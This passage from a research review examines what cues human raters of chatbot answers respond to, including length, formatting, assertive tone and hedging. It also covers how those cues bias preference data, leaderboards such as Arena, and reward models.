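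The results behind that average vary widely. The cues captured 93% of the improvement on votes from Arena, a public comparison site, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, although Sharma and colleagues had matched a reward model on part of the same dataset. The two HH-RLHF results aren't strictly comparable, since Movva's team also included conversations about harmful requests and measured success differently. A likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4 read the user's question before comparing the answers, whereas Movva's features come from the answers alone. Judging whether an answer is relevant or agrees with the user requires knowing what the user wrote. When Movva's team added information about how each answer related to its prompt, prediction from the embeddings on HH-RLHF improved from 0.647 to 0.674.

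Another way to do without a list is to ask a language model to explain the raters' choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a model each pair with the winner marked and ask for rules that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar rules, keep one from each group, and test whether a model applying that rule picks the same winners as the raters. The rules that best match the raters' choices form a short list of principles called a "constitution".

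In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer always won. They then derived a constitution, or list of rules, from half of the reversed data. GPT-4o with this constitution agreed with 61% of the choices in the other half, compared with 34% for a standard AI judge without one, so the rules had evidently captured something about the data. But in a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with rules derived from reversed data, so success also depends on the model that applies them. The researchers accept that the rules lose information and that other rules might fit equally well.

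Movva's team compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest cues each method found in each dataset. Of their own 50 cues, 43 reliably predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. These counts call for some caution because the team was testing its own method against a rival, but the methods also found different kinds of cues. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad rules about clarity or directness, and it missed Arena voters' preference for headings and lists. Both sets of cues contributed when the team combined them in one regression, so a developer might reasonably use both methods.

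### Cues that change sign

Raters favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured layouts in almost all the datasets. Most other cues mattered only in particular datasets, and some made an answer more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another.

The table gives some examples. HH-RLHF and PRISM both contain people's choices between chatbot answers, and PRISM's participants often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes.

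| Cue | Dataset | Win-rate difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Definitive opinion instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| Uncertainty in place of an answer | PRISM | −10 |
| Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |

The algorithm found these cues separately in each dataset, so similar descriptions may refer to slightly different things. The team therefore wrote one set of descriptions and had GPT-5-mini apply it to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The reversals between datasets remained. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped strongly on Arena, but in PRISM it counted against an answer more than any other cue. A critical stance that stressed harms was popular on Reddit and unpopular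 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among answers with deliberately different values.

The weight a regression assigns to a cue can depend heavily on how the cue is defined, as with uncertainty. PRISM's participants disliked firm opinions on contentious subjects, but they also disliked answers that expressed uncertainty and said little else. They apparently wanted a balanced answer with some substance. A single "uncertainty" cue would combine these two reactions, and its weight would depend on which kind of uncertain answer was more common in the data.

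The reversals don't prove that the groups of raters have different tastes, because the questions and answers also change from one dataset to the next, and these regressions can't separate their effects from those of the raters. For example, people upvote a Reddit comment partly because it is funny, but they may want something else from a chatbot when they ask about abortion. Whatever the cause, opposite weights can cancel out when a developer mixes the datasets. If informality has a positive weight in half of the data and an equally negative one in the other half, the combined weight is close to zero and describes neither group.

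### Correlations, missing cues and missing questions

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win-rate difference of −34 points. The raters were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. For example, a user who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event got advice on renting and thrift shopping, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got information about hosts that run on renewable energy. Sustainability was associated with straying from the question because the dataset's creators had prompted a model to write answers with "diverse values". Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

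Movva and colleagues say that their cues correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. This seriously limits what the cues can tell us about what raters care about, but it matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, since the model also learns from correlations. A model trained on this data might give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

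Regression can't estimate the weight of a cue that never differs within a pair. If both answers always have headings, for example, the choices contain no information about how raters react to headings. If a cue differs in only 1% of pairs, estimating its weight with the same precision takes about a hundred times as many pairs as for a cue that differs in all of them.

How the answers in a dataset differ depends on how the developers produced them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment used one model, prompted for variety, and its answers differed more in what they recommended. A developer could learn much more about raters' reactions to refusals from PRISM than from Community Alignment, even if the same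 people had rated both.

The number of cues that seem to matter also depends on the dataset. In the 2025 preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, 29 of 31 cues reliably predicted choices in Community Alignment, but only 7 of 22 did in Arena. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, and a larger sample makes weak effects easier to detect, so the counts don't show that its raters used more cues.

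Movva's team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They reasoned that correctness might decide most of those choices and that embeddings were unlikely to capture it. This makes sense for a study of subjective preferences, but without those questions, the results can't show whether raters put layout or tone ahead of accuracy.

None of the three regressions measures how well a cue predicts correctness. Hosking and colleagues relied on errors that crowdworkers reported, and Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which answer was more truthful. The 14-point penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF could be a bias against honest answers or a sensible reaction to unhelpful ones. The weights are also averages over many raters, who may disagree.

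### Do raters simply add cues up?

All three regressions assume that each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount. With raw word counts, going from 100 to 200 words would therefore count as much as going from 1,100 to 1,200. Coding only which answer is longer avoids this but discards the size of the difference.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, allow people to simplify each feature before they combine them. A person might ignore a feature, care only whether it passes a threshold, or give less and less credit for each extra unit. An "editing rule" h turns the feature's raw value into the value the person uses, and the model compares the totals:

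P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum over features of [h(A's value) − h(B's value)])

If every h is a straight line, this is ordinary logistic regression. The team also lets one feature change the rules for the others. They show that the basic model follows from a few assumptions about choices, mainly that the order of the options makes no difference, that comparisons of A with B and B with C determine the comparison of A with C, and that the effect of changing two features depends only on the effects of changing each separately.

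One study tested a model on people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One participant gave far more weight to the difference between no dependents and one than to the difference between one and two. This person also ignored the years of life a transplant would add unless the patient had no dependents. A standard logistic regression detected the importance of dependents but missed both rules.

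Yet the better description hardly improved prediction. For this participant, accuracy rose from 76% to 78%. The new model and logistic regression both averaged 90% across 15 people in one study, and they differed by at most one percentage point across 40 people in another. The gap was wider for simulated decision-makers programmed to use such rules, at 89% against 85%. A regression can therefore predict choices well and still misdescribe how people make them, so the 71.3% accuracy that Sharma and colleagues achieved calls for caution.

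The kidney task gave participants four or five listed facts about each patient, while a rater comparing two long answers has much messier information to weigh. Similar shortcuts seem plausible in ratings of AI answers, which Cousins and colleagues didn't study. A rater might give credit for the first citation and ignore the rest, or stop caring about tone after spotting a mistake. If half the pairs compared no citations with one and the other half compared four with five, an additive regression would give every extra citation the same moderate weight, understating the effect of the first and overstating that of the fifth. An experimenter could find the threshold by showing raters the same answer with zero, one and five citations.

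## Do raters favour long and formatted answers, and are such answers better?

A program can count words, headings and bullet points, so length and layout are the easiest cues to include in a regression. Their validity is harder to measure because someone also has to establish which answers are right.

### How Arena separates a model from its style

In 2024, some Arena users doubted its rankings because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, stood near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people expected from using them. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, attributed part of this discrepancy to the length and formatting of the answers. It introduced "style control" to separate those effects from a model's other strengths.

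Arena ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives one score to each AI model instead of each answer. Style control adds four cues to this regression: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, lists and bold text.

P(A wins) = sigmoid(A's model score − B's model score + sum over cues of [weight × relative difference in the cue])

LMSYS calculates the relative difference in length as (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length), then normalises it. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between short answers than between long ones. Before normalising, an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02.

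The model scores need to stay in the regression because, if stronger models also write longer answers, a regression on length alone would attribute wins to length that came from the models' other abilities. With the scores included, the weight on length comes mainly from repeated comparisons between the same models. It is positive if a model wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's.

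LMSYS published its first weights in August 2024. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported new weights from a regression that also included emojis and tone.

| Cue | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. Under the same conditions, an answer with one standard deviation more list formatting wins only 51% of the time. Emojis had almost no weight in 2025, and a very positive tone had about as much weight as headings.

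Length accounts for part of the apparent effect of formatting, because longer answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the weight on bold text rose from 0.019 to 0.056.

When LMSYS controlled for all four cues, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. How far a model moves depends on both the weights and how unusual its style is. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, and to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for formatting.

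The models in that ranking are now old, but LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025 and found the style weights fairly stable over time. Arena still uses the method and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

The regression has changed since 2024. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry as its default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one-to-one chats that it had converted into comparisons. In these votes, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns of the conversation came from a model by the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had for length.

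### A second leaderboard

Style has a similar influence on votes collected elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally see two answers during ordinary conversations. They can choose one, or call both good or both bad. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These differences in length are very large, and the win rates are raw, so they also reflect any other advantages of the models that write longer answers.

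Scale AI then controlled for length, Markdown (the code that produces headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for Markdown, but was ninth again with all three controls.

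Small effects can cause such changes because the top models are close together. In the published ranking, the first two models were 19 points apart, so the first should beat the second about 53% of the time.

More surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, in which case they were using a cue that isn't in the text. But Scale AI accepts that something it did not measure could explain the result. Question difficulty is one candidate, since versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering were slower and beat the ordinary versions on harder questions.

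Liu (2026), a blogger who analysed about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025, examined how much of the preference for length is a preference for stronger models. The weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. This fits the idea that strong models win for other reasons and also write more. Paragraph structure and bullet points, however, became more important in these closer matchups.

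This test can hide part of the effect of length because it matches models by overall win rate, which already includes whatever a model gained from long answers. If voters like length and a wordy model has the same win rate as a terse one, the wordy model is probably weaker in other respects. Arena's regression avoids this problem by estimating the models' scores and the style weights together.

### Formatting at equal length

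After controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found a win-rate difference of +19 points on Arena for answers that used Markdown headings, lists and bold text. In Community Alignment, the difference was −48 points for answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points, so if two answers are otherwise even, the one with bullet points wins about 74% of the time.

The Arena figure is much larger than LMSYS's weights suggest. For an answer that leads by one unit on each of lists, headings and bold text, the weights add up to 0.074, or a win-rate difference of about 4 points. The two analyses measure formatting differently, and Movva's regression, unlike LMSYS's, doesn't control for which model wrote each answer. If the better models on Arena also used more Markdown, some of the 19 points are due to model quality rather than formatting.

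That can't explain the Community Alignment result, since a single model wrote all of those answers, but their content could still differ. The same raters favoured concrete steps over abstract advice about mindset by 17 points, and concrete steps fit naturally into a list. Because Movva's team estimated each effect separately, a preference for steps could make the preference for bullet points look larger than it is, though it seems unlikely to account for most of the 48-point difference.

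Raters favour long answers, and they often favour formatted answers over plain ones of the same length. But neither regression includes a measure of correctness, so we can't tell from them how often raters prefer a long or well-formatted wrong answer to a short, plain correct one.

### Completeness or padding?

Whether extra words make an answer better depends on the question. "Which vitamin deficiency causes pellagra?" can be answered in one word, niacin, and a paragraph about symptoms would be padding. "How would a doctor recognise pellagra?" requires a description of the rash, diarrhoea and dementia. If a dataset consists largely of questions like the second, length will be a valid cue to completeness, but a rater who learned to trust it there would be misled by long answers to questions like the first.

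Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured padding on questions where a short answer is enough. They wrote 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "fix this", factual questions such as the capital of Australia, and requests for a single line of code. For each one, they also wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that was still correct and clear. Padding is then the number of characters beyond that answer:

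padding = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the minimal answer)

Across 76 models, the typical amount of padding varied by about a factor of ten. The measure doesn't show whether users mind the padding. Someone who asks for a shell command may welcome a sentence explaining it, but the measure counts every character of that sentence as excess. It also works only where people can agree on a minimal answer, which rules out most requests for advice or analysis.

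Whether length is a good sign can also depend on the criterion. Suppose that each statement in an answer has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with four statements then has an 81% chance of being free of errors, and one with twelve has only a 54% chance. But the longer answer is more likely to include the fact that the user needed. A rater told to penalise any error should therefore be wary of long answers, while a rater told to reward coverage has some reason to like them. A rater told only to pick the better answer has to decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

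Some direct evidence suggests that wordiness can go with error. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones and models were wordier when they were less certain. They also describe a 2024 test by Chiang and Lee, which used questions whose answers were already stated in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF produced long calculations anyway and sometimes introduced mistakes. GPT-4, used as a stand-in for a reward model, tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and a short alternative was right.

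The models were mostly older, and the judge in the second study was an AI. The results show that length can be associated with lower quality on some tasks, so it can't be treated as a general sign of quality, but they don't show that long answers are usually worse.

On tasks that require several steps, longer answers may well be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the problem is likely to be both longer and better. Style control would then attribute to length some wins that came from the reasoning, and so give too little credit to a model whose answers are long because they are thorough. A style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long and equally formatted, which may not be the model that is right more often.

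### Do longer explanations help people catch errors?

The length of an answer might affect how well a rater can tell whether it is right, even if length is a poor sign of correctness. A longer explanation gives the rater more to check, but it may also tire them or make a weak conclusion look well supported.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 24 working professionals judged 15 GPT-5 explanations of short critical-thinking problems, such as whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Eight explanations were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed only the final conclusion, so it no longer matched the reasoning. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated probability of each correct judgment, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

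| Length of explanation | Accepted a right explanation | Rejected a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% (53–85%) | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% (72–88%) | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% (54–93%) | 31% (17–49%) |

Participants accepted about 75% of the short wrong explanations and 72% of the short right ones, so their verdicts on short explanations barely depended on whether the explanation was right. With long explanations, they did only slightly better than chance.

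The better result for medium-length explanations is based on very little data. There were only seven wrong explanations across the three groups, each from a different problem. If the medium-length errors happened to be easier to spot, the same pattern would appear even if length had no effect. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, but it can't do this reliably with only two or three problems per group. It also didn't allow for differences between participants, so the already wide intervals may still be too narrow.

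The lengths and errors tested are also limited in what they can represent. The "long" explanations had at most 150 words, far fewer than many chatbot answers. Every error was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning before it, so a careful reader could catch it without outside knowledge, and several participants did notice what one called a "switch at the end". By contrast, nothing in the text of the pellagra answer that blames thiamine reveals the mistake, so reading more of it wouldn't help.

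The study's best-supported finding is that people often accepted wrong explanations, whatever their length. They accepted short and long wrong explanations at similar rates, so the study does not support a simple rule that more text makes people more likely to accept an answer. It also does not measure whether length is a valid sign of correctness, because the researchers chose which explanations would be wrong.

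### Adding words without content

An experiment can separate padding from completeness by changing one while holding the other fixed. The researcher starts with a short answer of, say, 80 words and writes two 160-word versions. The padded version restates the question, repeats the conclusion and adds generic caveats, but contains no new information. The expanded version adds relevant facts. People who aren't raters check that the padding adds neither facts nor errors. Raters then compare the versions without knowing how they were made.

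Suppose the padded version beats the short one 55% of the time and the expanded version beats the short one 65% of the time. In log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, these advantages are 0.20 and 0.62. If the effects of length and content add up, about a third of the expanded answer's advantage comes from its length alone and the rest from its added content. A regression on ordinary votes would have combined both effects in a single weight on length.

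The design is more informative when some answers are wrong. Researchers can then pair a padded wrong answer with a short right one and count how often the extra words change which one raters choose. Developers need this figure because a slight preference for length does little harm when raters can easily see which answer is right, but may determine their choice when they can't.

It is hard to test the effect of layout by showing raters the same answer with and without headings or bullet points. Turning a paragraph into a list often removes words such as "because" and "unless", which are part of the argument, and adding headings adds text. If raters prefer the list, they may be responding to a simpler claim. Researchers can avoid this by changing only line breaks, bullet marks and bold type, though the result will sometimes read awkwardly.

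LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, because its regression could only find correlations. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* likewise proposes testing versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. It also proposes recording reading time, because longer answers take longer to read. Raters who are paid by the task and short of time may stop reading a long answer before they reach an error.

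## Does confident wording hide errors from raters?

Raters can miss an error in a confidently worded answer even if they read the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues tested this by changing the tone of answers and counting the errors that raters reported.

### Changing the tone of an answer

Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For most of these answers, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use technical language like an expert. Crowdworkers saw the request and the answer but not the instruction.

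The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers themselves also checked 300 answers for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error or an inconsistency with the request. It excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when the instruction called for caution.

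| Instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every condition, especially when the answers sounded authoritative. They reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. As a result, they rated the cautious answers as having the most factual errors and the authoritative answers as having the fewest, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones.

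Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably did little checking. They earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of answers, and median pay in the study was above £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in both answers.

An authoritative tone may also have hidden errors that raters could spot without outside knowledge, such as repetition. Crowdworkers marked repetition in 1.2% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For cautious answers, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. If this difference is real, an authoritative tone makes people read less critically in general, as well as making them less likely to look things up.

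In terms of the lens model, crowdworkers treated assertiveness as a sign of accuracy, but in these answers it was, if anything, a sign of error. Complexity was a better cue, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, and slightly fewer than in the baseline. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, so they gave this partly valid cue almost no weight. They did report fewer inconsistencies in complex answers, as did the researchers.

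The evidence on complexity is thin, however, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per condition. Their percentages imply factual errors in roughly 11 complex answers, 12 baseline answers and 15 simple ones, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The effect of tone on crowdworkers is better supported. The gap between the error rates found by crowdworkers and by the researchers grew from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for authoritative ones, a change that chance alone would rarely produce. But the researchers knew what they expected to find, and they accept that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

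Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Refusals may also have reduced errors, if the models refused the requests they would have handled worst. Both explanations are possible even though the hidden instruction set the tone regardless of what a model knew. The experiment shows that tone can mislead raters, but not how often it does so in ordinary answers, where a model might sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

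### Do assertive answers get better ratings?

Across the answers, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Different people rated style and quality, so these correlations can't come from individual raters giving similar scores to everything about an answer they liked. But people may perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions provide a little evidence on whether assertiveness itself affects quality scores. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while authoritative ones scored only slightly above the baseline. Raters seem to have penalised a lack of confidence more than they rewarded extra confidence.

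If more assertive answers get higher ratings, training on ratings could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. Llama 2 also changed its style more when told to. Asked how to make sloe gin, it normally warned that doing so at home might be illegal, but when told to sound authoritative, it went straight to the ingredients in a cheerful tone.

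This comparison is weak evidence about RLHF. The two models had different base models, differed fourfold in size and were trained on different data, and any of these could explain the difference in tone. Both had also been trained on human preferences in some form. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model was the more "humble" one. The researchers call the result preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

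In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked earlier and later versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to answer questions and say how certain they were. The base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. The GPT-3 version that had only learned from example answers still hedged more often than it expressed certainty, which suggests that RLHF caused the shift. OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, but comparing models within the same family makes a difference in base models a less likely explanation.

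### How likely do people think an answer is to be right?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right, whereas marking errors requires a rater to decide whether an error is present. The questions were hard for non-specialists, so participants had to rely mainly on the explanation.

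The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to the option it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

People are well calibrated if answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If people were 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers were right, the difference would be 0.30. The researchers also calculated AUC, here the chance that a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong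 one.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and the last column of the table shows those results.

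| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, normal explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

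With normal explanations, people separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' own probabilities did much better, so the explanations left out available information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed 71% of the gap in calibration error between people and the model for GPT-3.5, and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, it made people better calibrated than the model.

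Part of the original overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, which gave them many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample correctly but only 63% of the chosen questions. A participant who knew roughly how often such models are right would have looked overconfident. This doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether people ranked right answers above wrong ones.

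The benefit of matched wording is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same estimates they were testing. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.203 and its AUC was 0.649, both still better than with normal explanations.

People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the multiple-choice answers.

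Telling a model to sound unsure can change its argument as well as its tone. On one multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When told to explain very briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities, then named another option as correct. Participants who lost confidence in that answer may have been reacting to the bad argument rather than to the words "not sure".

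### Raters dislike hedges more than they like certainty

Zhou and colleagues separated tone from content by showing people only the opening words of an AI's answer. In a trivia game about capital cities, 25 participants saw a question and a phrase such as "I'm certain it's…" or "I think it's…", then chose to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on it about 90% of the time when it used a plain opening such as "The answer is…", which doesn't mention certainty.

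Preference data shows a similar but much weaker pattern. In the datasets used to train an open reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. They didn't generally prefer added certainty. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the hedged texts were also less accurate or less helpful, which may explain part of this small penalty.

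The reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges much more heavily. It scored only the opening words of answers, such as "I think it's", with nothing after them. Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged answers would mean that raters almost always chose the plain one, which they didn't. The reward model had probably seen few such fragments in training, so these scores may be a poor guide to how it scores complete answers.

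In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, on complete answers. They kept each answer the same and added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, then an unhedged wrong answer. All five ranked the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. These results show what models learn from preference data and don't directly measure human raters, but the bias has survived in recent models.

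Raters don't prefer firm answers on every subject. In PRISM's often contentious conversations, definitive opinions had a win-rate difference of −8 points. But Movva and colleagues found that refusing to give any personal opinion on a controversial topic did even worse, at −14 points. They also found that answers to questions about abortion gained 11 points if they gave substantive information.

A rater who doesn't know the facts may accept the false claim "Pellagra comes from a lack of thiamine" because its firm tone makes it sound like knowledge. Raters can more easily object to a firm moral claim such as "Abortion is wrong", because it openly takes a side and they don't need to look anything up to disagree.

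### Does confident wording go with accuracy?

Whether raters are right to penalise hedges depends on how often hedged answers are wrong. In tests of nine models from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 53% of answers expressing certainty were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing. Wording was therefore a useful cue for ranking answers, but a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would have been wrong nearly half the time.

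Confident wording was a less useful cue in some later models. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but about 15% of its strongly worded answers were still wrong. For the Llama models, 39% and 49% of strongly worded answers were wrong, and accuracy hardly varied with wording. A rater who learned to trust confident answers from GPT-4o would gain little from doing the same with Llama 3.1.

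Moore (2026) found in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that the confidence of current models also exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, although two models did better than the human tester.

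Confidence can also fail to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify which of several answers a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence mostly indicated which model was answering. This is one narrow task, and in all three studies from 2026 the models stated their confidence explicitly. Most raters see only the tone of an ordinary answer, which might be a better or worse guide.

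Rewriting gives a more direct test of wording because the source text fixes how certain the result should sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. According to an AI judge, 38% to 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. The judge matched the consensus of human readers better than a typical individual reader did. When the models rewrote findings as news, three raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often.

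In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause, although the evidence was the same. A rater who saw only the paraphrase could not tell that the model had added the certainty. These results concern rewriting, and a model may behave differently when it answers a question from its own knowledge.

Readers also disagree about how confident a given phrase sounds. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), crowdworkers in seven languages gave a lower and upper limit for how confident an AI sounded that its answer was correct. Some of their ranges for the same answer didn't overlap, even after the researchers excluded people who misread clear expressions of certainty or doubt. Rathi and colleagues also found that bilingual people were more willing to rely on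 a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. GPT-4o and the Llama models hedged more in Japanese, but the extra hedging gave readers little added protection because they took the hedges less seriously.

### What happens when hedges mark the errors?

Hedges can help people reject wrong answers when they appear only on those answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI and decided at each turn whether to accept its contribution. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns stayed about the same.

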